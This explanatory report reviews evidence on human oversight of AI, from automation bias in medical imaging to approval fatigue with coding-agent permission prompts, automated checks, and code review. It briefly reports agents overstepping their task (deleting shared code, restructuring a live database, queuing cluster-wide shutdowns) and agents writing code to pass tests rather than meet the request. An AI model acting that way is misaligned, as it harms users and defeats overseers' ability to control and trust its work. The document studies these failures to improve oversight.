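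| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If that figure counts readings, only about 12% of the examinations had a second reader. The radiologists saved time on the examinations least likely to show cancer.

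Interval cancers are diagnosed between screening rounds, after a clear mammogram. They reveal what both the radiologists and the software missed. Unlike the safety officer's dashboard in the brain-scan example, a count of interval cancers still works if every radiologist has stopped noticing the software's misses. In MASAI, the rate met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, although the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

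In this arrangement, radiologists kept doing the work they had trained for, with at least one reading every mammogram, and nobody had to monitor the AI for failures. The software helped mainly by directing the second reader to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, and it did so whether or not anyone was paying attention to it. If a score was wrong, the woman normally missed a second reading but still had the first.

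Vigilance still mattered when the software scored a cancer as low risk, because the examination went to a single radiologist, who could see that the software had found little. The ten British readers missed so many cancers in the same situation. In MASAI, gains elsewhere made up for any such losses, but the trial does not show that radiologists caught the cancers the software missed. It also cannot separate the benefit of sorting the examinations from the benefit of showing radiologists the software's findings. The trial tested one system in one country, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

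### Comparing the remedies

When his mammography results came out, Dratsch suggested that hospitals could guard against errors by showing doctors how confident the system is, teaching them how it reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions (Imaging Technology News, 2023). Researchers have since tested some of these ideas and several others.

Doctors who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and they stay in practice. Sánchez recommends this order but classes its effect on diagnosis as untested. A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, comes close to testing it. Doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This result gives no reason to require either order, but average performance does not show which order is safer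 when the AI is wrong.

The physicians in the dermatology experiment all gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, but wrong AI answers with convincing citations still misled them. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so it can't show whether answering first helped a little. Answering first can also make people reluctant to change their minds. When those physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its answer about 36% of the time. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The researchers suggested that some doctors had dismissed correct advice because it contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this.

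The strongest reason for doctors to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer may be the record this leaves. If they enter their own answer first, a hospital can count how often the AI's answer leads them to abandon a correct one. The knee clinicians could not have given a hospital that count.

**Second readers.** A second doctor adds less protection if both doctors use the same AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, two radiologists read each of 758 mammogram examinations, half of them with cancer, and resolved their disagreements. They caught 307 of the 379 cancers without AI and 284 with it, but their false alarms fell from 124 to 53 with AI. The change looks partly like a stricter threshold for raising the alarm, which would be sensible in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Even so, the second reader did not make up for the cancers that radiologists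 missed when they had the AI.

Hiding the AI's results from the radiologists avoids this. In another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as a third reader and the two radiologists could not see its results, so its misses could not make them less careful. If the AI's score passed a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement outperformed ordinary double reading. But two people still read every mammogram, so the hospital does not get the workload reduction that MASAI achieved.

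Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. A second reader who sees the first reader's conclusion is therefore not fully independent.

**Showing uncertainty.** The Beijing researchers displayed the AI's confidence beside each diagnosis, highlighted in colour. They had shown the clinicians examples of wrong diagnoses and warned them not to trust the AI when its confidence was low. The AI still misled clinicians most often in a range where its displayed confidence was only 25%.

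A more drastic option is to hide the AI's doubtful diagnoses. The same researchers estimated that withholding the AI's answer on 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 41.7% of the misleading cases while losing only 3.2% of the helpful corrections. But they assumed that a clinician who sees no answer behaves like one who never had an AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. On the diagnoses where the AI was likely to mislead, they made the right treatment decision 62% of the time alone and 50% when they saw its predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician restored some of the lost accuracy.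 However, clinicians who saw the message failed more often to give a treatment that the patient needed, especially if they had not used AI in their work before. They seem to have taken the missing prediction as a hint that nothing was wrong, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean that.

The most encouraging result comes from giving doctors a second opinion on the AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with chatbot recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

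The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be slight. The trial tested the two additions together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The traffic light has an advantage over the knee software's confidence display because it comes from models other than the one that made the mistake. The light would fail if all the models made the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer could do as much harm as a convincing citation.

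Explaining the AI's reasoning has had mixed results. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, highlighting the parts of the image behind the AI's conclusion cut automation bias from 36% to about 17% of the cases with planted disagreements, but only six radiologists took part. An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations.

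Regular practice without AI has the least evidence behind it, although Bainbridge's argument for hands-on control applies to doctors as much as to plant operators. The Norwegian doctors kept their skills after a period with AI, but the trial had no group that used AI throughout, so it is unclear whether the break from AI made a difference.

Such sessions would also let a hospital measure whether its doctors' unaided performance had changed, which Sánchez proposes as a subject for research. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as big as the one in Poland, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI before it introduced the software and another 820 afterwards. No doctor in the Norwegian trial performed more than 325 in any phase. A large department could check itself this way, but it could rarely tell whether a particular doctor was losing skill.

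## Approving a coding agent's actions one at a time

A programmer checking a coding agent's next step often has only a line of code to go on, whereas a doctor checking an AI's answer can usually compare it with the scan or the case history. The programmer may also get another request ten seconds later.

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug. The agent reads and edits files, runs commands on the user's computer, and uses the results to choose its next step. It sometimes works this way for hours. Most of its commands are harmless, but some could delete files, damage a live database or send private data to the wrong place.

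Before a step that could do harm, the agent pauses and shows a permission prompt, which is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the prompt shows the proposed action, and the user can approve it, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind. In "Manual mode", the prompts cover most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to *permission modes* in Anthropic's documentation.

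Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe approval prompts as the simplest and most common safeguard for coding agents. Nobody has to list every dangerous command in advance, and the person who knows the task makes the decision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records that Claude Code could only read files by default and needed explicit approval to edit them or run commands. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that four of the five commercial agents they examined relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time.

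Anthropic keeps a log of the kinds of incidents that approval prompts should catch, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code from a server, and another tried to restructure a live database. Both agents were working on the user's task but went beyond what the user intended.

### Do users read the prompts?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe.

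*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that approved 713 of 720 requests (99%) in an illustrative sample of OpenAI's own use. The two products send different requests for review, but by this comparison a refusal rate of 3% is not obviously too low.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts editing. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they don't approve everything they are shown. But a plan is easier to object to than a permission prompt, because it describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language, and a user can reject it because they would prefer a different approach. Permission prompts show one technical step at a time, dozens or hundreds of times a day.

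People's accounts of their own habits are better evidence of approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

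Salerno and colleagues advise tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. The option to stop asking makes a lasting rule out of a single approval, even one given out of fatigue. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

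*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A more attentive user would have made little difference in many of these cases, because there was no prompt to read or the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

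### The planted command

To test whether people stop a dangerous command when they see one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

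Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, its automated alternative to approval prompts. In auto mode, most file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. A second language model assesses most other actions before they run. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision.

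The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after they had already answered 50 or more prompts. The check did equally well regardless of session length.

The decline is what one would expect from approval fatigue, and it resembles the fading attention that psychologists have measured in people who keep watch for long periods. But fatigue may not explain all of it. People who click without reading get through more prompts, so careless testers could be overrepresented among those who had answered 50. Anthropic does not say whether it allowed for this.

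Fatigue also accounts for only a small part of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so breaks and shorter sessions would not by themselves have made the prompts an effective safeguard. The testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts, or they may have failed to recognise the danger.

A catch rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic measured false alarms separately, on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and found that an earlier version of the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. That version missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had overstepped. Such a small sample gives only a rough estimate, but the mistakes were real rather than planted.

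### What a person adds to the check

Anthropic also reported that the check stopped 800 commands that a person approved and people stopped 6 commands that the check allowed. The remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

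If the person and the check failed independently, the number of commands that both missed would be

1,053 × (910 / 1,053) × (116 / 1,053) ≈ 100.

The actual number was 110. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. If the failures had been independent, testers would have caught about 16. The joint total still looks close to independence because testers caught so few commands overall.

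The check and the person together would stop 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the check alone and 143 for the person alone. An organisation that used both could claim two layers of oversight, but nearly all of the protection would come from the check.

The estimate is imprecise because six catches are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 11%. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few commands, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the overlap.

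The person and the check may miss the same commands because they have similar information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. For example, a standard command for clearing temporary files deletes whatever the project's settings specify, which could be harmless clutter or could include the source code. Anyone who judges the command only by its wording will treat the two cases alike. This is only a possible explanation for Anthropic's result, since its planted commands were meant to look dangerous. Perhaps some looked less alarming than others, both to people and to the model.

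In daily use, a person reviewing the actions that the check lets through would have an even harder job than one would expect from these counts. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check stops 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it would let through about 995,000, of which 110 would be dangerous. A person approving all of these would see a dangerous one about once in 9,000 prompts. If they caught 5% of the dangerous actions, they would stop five or six of the 110, or one for roughly every 175,000 prompts.

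The check would block about 4,900 actions, of which 890, or 18%, would be dangerous. A person who reviewed only blocked actions would therefore answer far fewer prompts, and a much larger share of them would involve dangerous actions. The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, but the contrast holds whenever dangerous actions are rare and the check is fairly accurate.

### Would real users do better?

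There are good reasons to think 13.6% is too low for a developer at work. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing of their own to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is where the testers were. Some may have approved the command because they correctly assumed it could do no harm there.

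Real users also know what they meant by their instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in the earlier version, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. The person who gave the instruction is well placed to catch that mistake. A tester had little chance to do so, because the task was somebody else's and the command was unrelated to it.

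In two other experiments, people stopped a much larger share of bad requests. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, in which seven of 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

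| Experiment | Bad requests | Share of bad requests that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 planted in a session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

These participants worked in short sessions, only had to judge requests, and saw a bad request every two or three prompts. Those conditions make bad requests easier to catch, so the higher figures are no better a guide to ordinary work than Anthropic's. But the higher figures do show that people can recognise many unwanted actions when the task is small and the requests are clear.

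In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, how often people approved unsafe requests also depended heavily on the prompt. In one scenario, a user wants the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it has built from the raw invoices. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file. When the prompt gave a short description of each action, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log cut it to 33%. When the prompt used the same facts to state their combined consequence, the rate was 24%, though the drop from 33% could be due to chance.

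The better prompts took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the fullest prompt, so a hundred decisions would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. Volunteers also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. A user might accept these drawbacks for a few important decisions, but probably not for every command.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data, and a model graded the harm in each one. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic did not assign people to the two modes at random, so those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or more experience. Flagged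 sessions may also differ from the rest.

Anthropic describes three cases where the check stopped its own staff's agents from doing damage. In one, an agent was about to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended other people's work. These cases show that the check can prevent serious harm, but a company choosing examples for an announcement will naturally pick successes.

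The announcement came a week before Anthropic began making auto mode the default, and the company has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without interruption. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constantly asking users to approve actions does not produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

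Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its engineers earlier wrote that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. This is consistent with the study if the review is a separate task, done by someone who knows the system and has time to look at the effects. Neither Anthropic's study nor the two smaller experiments measured how well such a reviewer does. The poor results apply to people who have to answer repeated prompts in the middle of other work.

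### Dividing the work

Interactive terminal sessions in Claude Code now start in auto mode on every plan, with a few exceptions, such as organisations that use its settings for protected health data. Anthropic's documentation describes dividing the work so that the user's attention is kept for a small number of decisions.

| Action or situation | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| Reading files, or editing them inside the project | Usually goes ahead without review |
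| Running most other commands | The automated check decides |
| The check blocks an action | The agent looks for another way, and the user can review the block |
| The check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total | Prompts return, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action |
| Deleting the whole disk or the user's home folder | The check cannot approve it |

If the check reaches no verdict, the action does not run. Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions or require a prompt before particular commands.

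Codex uses a similar approach. In a sample of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an enclosed area where the agent can reach only certain files and has no network access. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. The reviewer caught 90% of the artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, so reducing interruptions from 720 to three means that some errors are missed.

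In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a model to argue that sending more actions to a person for review can make a system less safe, because each request uses up attention that a later one may need. Turan assumes that reviewers tire and does not measure whether they do, but the falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers suggests that they do.

Fewer interruptions help only if the person is then willing to refuse. Yan tested this with 44 participants who had an automated reviewer. The reviewer let eight of the 18 actions run and passed ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. One was a harmless call to the airport, which most people allowed, but they also approved the other six 40% of the time, and those included reading private messages and posting the user's travel plans in public.

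Firm rules avoid this step, but people seem reluctant to set them. Yan asked another 35 participants to decide in advance whether the agent could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. They could answer "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the unwanted actions that later went ahead were ones the person approved when the agent asked. An outright ban, like the one Anthropic places on sending secrets to outsiders, does not depend on anyone's judgement in the moment. It is also inflexible, so it suits only actions that a user almost never wants.

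A sandbox limits the damage a mistaken action can do, no matter who approved it. Willison prefers this approach and wants agents to run without access to data or tools that could cause harm. But useful work often needs that access. Anthropic notes that users have to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

Handing routine approval to a model also creates a new system that someone has to oversee. Michael and Roesner found that the automated reviewers in commercial agents gave users little insight into their decisions or control over them. Claude Code's agent and its check both run on Claude models by default, so both could misinterpret something in the same way and the error would go undetected. Checking for this is part of systemic oversight and takes different skills from answering prompts. Many experienced developers have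 also moved from approving single steps to watching the work as a whole.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend several ways to support the people who still approve actions. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, after an automatic check has handled whatever needs no judgement. Organisations could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, and separate the job of reviewing from the job of finishing the work, since a user who wants the task finished has a reason to approve the agent's actions. They could also plant known errors, as Anthropic did, and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

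## How experienced developers supervise coding agents

A developer who no longer approves each command can still watch the agent's progress, interrupt it and inspect the finished code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how Claude Code users move towards this way of working. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work it does before it stops or the user stops it), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

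### Better supervision or more trust?

Anthropic suggests that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Someone who approves every step can reject a bad one at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. If so, experienced users' more frequent interruptions suggest that they are paying attention, and perhaps that they have learned when to intervene.

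The figures also fit a less reassuring explanation. Users may come to trust the agent and give it harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could explain the extra interruptions. It also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect users changing the default to suit their preferences.

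A higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that a user catches a larger share of mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose users interrupt only to correct mistakes. If 10% of a new user's turns go wrong and the user catches half of them, the user interrupts in 5% of turns and misses mistakes in another 5%. An experienced user who catches 90% of the same mistakes interrupts in 9% of turns and misses mistakes in 1%. But another user might take on harder work, where 18% of turns go wrong, and still catch only half of the mistakes. That user also interrupts in 9% of turns, but misses mistakes in another 9%.

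In real use, developers interrupt coding agents for different reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came when developers had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves.

The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to follow the same users over time, on tasks of similar difficulty, and plant known mistakes. They could then measure what share of them each user caught, how many harmless turns each user interrupted, and whether users interrupted before the damage occurred.

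### Knowing the subject and knowing how to code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more than it corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can specify the reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

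The model also judged whether each session achieved what the user wanted. "Verified success" also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the task, or the user's confirmation.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

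When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The comparison is between sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, and users with the same broad type of occupation.

A professional background in software mattered less. In sessions that changed code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. For partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%. Occupation is only a rough measure of coding skill, though, since many scientists and analysts also write programs.

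The result for subject knowledge is plausible but partly circular. The expertise rating and the judgement of success came from the same transcript, so a user may look more expert because the session went smoothly. Anthropic also did not follow the code after the session ended, so the study is better evidence about steering an agent towards a goal than about finding faults in its code. For example, an accountant can confirm that a script balances the books without noticing that it exposes customers' data. Experts also have more to check, because each of their instructions set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

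### The shortcuts developers take

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, mostly at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, drafted a plan with it and split the work into small tasks. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing the result, which was slow because there was so much unfamiliar code and because they had to review it all again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else.

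To save time, several developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One said he looked at the plan and did not care what happened in between. A plan is shorter than the code and easier to understand, but the agent may not have followed it. Other developers in the same interviews complained that agents ignored instructions or forgot earlier technical decisions.

Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Suppose a developer asks for a function that refunds what a customer paid, and all the tests use full-price orders. A function that refunds the list price will pass them all but overpay every customer who had a discount. An agent can make this worse by writing code to satisfy the tests. *Building to the Test* (2026) concludes that if an agent can run the checker during development, a passing score does not show that it built what the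 user requested. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. That might work, but someone would have to think of testing a discounted order.

A third habit was to look for anything odd by skimming the code, the agent's explanation or a diagram of the changes. Developers also deferred to the agent in areas they didn't know well. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit." Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed, which helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

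Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair, since nobody can examine everything an agent produces, but the interviews don't show how many faults got through. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, and 12 named losing their own understanding of the code.

### Do people understand code they didn't write?

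A controlled experiment supports the second worry. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files, while the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own code and extended it with only the chatbot to help.

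The agent group finished the first task faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on the questions. The two groups did about equally well on the extension, but the agent group did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. The agent seems to have given students better code to start from but left them less able to extend it.

Careful review helped only a little, if at all. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. But the groups were small, and the file-by-file group had also scored higher on a quiz beforehand. They still scored below the average for students who wrote their own code.

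A developer can fail to understand one program without losing the ability to program. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment in which Shen and Tamkin studied 52 software developers. Developers who used AI while learning did worse afterwards without it, and those who delegated the coding or debugging to it scored lowest, although these subgroups were small. This is evidence that delegation can stop people from acquiring a skill. It is less clear whether experienced developers lose skills they already have, and the same is true of doctors.

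### Finding the faults

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI review agents on real bugs from GitHub projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was added to the main project, and the other half were found only later. The best agent, when allowed five findings per change, caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

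Out of every 100 bugs, people caught 50, the agent caught about 72, and the two together caught about 82. People caught about 36% of the bugs that the agent missed, much higher than the 5% of dangerous commands that testers caught in the permission-prompt experiment. But the 36% depends on the even split between early and late bugs, which the researchers chose. The sample also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

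*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agent-written code turns into rubber-stamping, so an independent agent should review it and people should handle only uncertain or risky changes. The bugs that only people caught are a reason to keep some human review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) also found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code, which suggests that many reviewers were reading the AI-generated code.

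The argument about volume is harder to answer. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. Even at 500 lines an hour, a colleague would need 30 hours to read 15,000 lines. Nobody could realistically read all the code in the case study's project. Instead, the team turned confirmed faults into tests and added the lessons to a rulebook for later work. This makes good use of each fault found, but someone still has to find the first of each kind.

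### Does supervising agents wear people out?

Mitchell and colleagues combine older research on automation with recent work on agents, including the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Agents can do costly or irreversible things, and neither advance testing nor a review of the output catches every mistake. Somebody therefore has to supervise them as they run.
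2. That person needs sustained attention, situation awareness, critical judgement and knowledge of the subject.
3. Current products overload these abilities. Users pursue their own goals while trying to follow a fast stream of plans, actions and explanations, some of them misleading.
4. Long use of automation also weakens these abilities, because people exercise them less.
5. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed output, training may produce more of it, and users will then scrutinise it even less.

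They conclude that developers should treat the mental needs of overseers as seriously as the capabilities of agents.

The third step has good support from the interviews and from the testers who approved dangerous commands. The fourth has weaker support because much of the direct evidence on coding comes from students and learners studied for a few hours. The fifth is a hypothesis about training that Mitchell and colleagues call "potential." The first is too broad for much software work. If an agent works on a separate copy of the code, a developer can review the result before anyone uses it and discard it if it is bad. Live supervision matters most when the agent can send messages, spend money or delete the only copy of something.

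Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The autonomy study shows people adapting, but it can't show whether they adapt well.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, that reading them takes attention that is already running short, and that no screen design eliminates the fatigue of a long session.

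The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences can reward output that people like but should question. Their reply doesn't address a narrower objection, that an imperfect automated check can still do a particular job better than a person, as Anthropic's did on dangerous commands. It may be better to give that job to the automated check than to help a person do it.

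Proposals for supervising coding agents include deliberate pauses before consequential steps. The user might have to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind. Interfaces should help people regain situation awareness during and after a run, and someone should check the agent's summary against the raw log. Employers should rotate people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, protect time for practice without AI, and drop output targets that discourage scrutiny.

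Mitchell and colleagues draw these ideas from other research and do not test them on people who supervise agents. Evidence from other settings is mixed. Practice on failures helped the students in Berlin, but the dermatologists who gave their own answers first still followed wrong advice when its citations seemed to support it.

### Amazon's disputed review rules

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

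Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. But Roytburg also cites internal documents obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice-president Dave Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV cites a Business Insider report of a 90-day reset covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document changes and get two reviews before releasing them.

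The denial and the reported reset may both be accurate, since a rule that covers every change to a critical system isn't specific to AI tools. The sign-off requirement remains in dispute, but Amazon confirms that it had earlier made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, after an interruption to its cloud service that the press had linked to its AI coding tools.

In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have checked the page's age, but a second reviewer who saw only the resulting change might have noticed nothing odd unless the change record named the source or the reviewer knew that the system had changed. A reviewer who asked the same AI tool might have received the same wrong answer.

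Amazon also says its systems let the error have a wider impact than it should have. A standard protection is staged release, in which a company sends a change to a small share of its servers first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. If something does, rollback restores the previous version. Suppose a faulty change stops checkout. If the company releases it everywhere and takes six hours to fix it, no customer can check out for six hours. If the change reaches only 1% of customers and the company rolls it back after ten minutes, the average loss is six seconds per customer.

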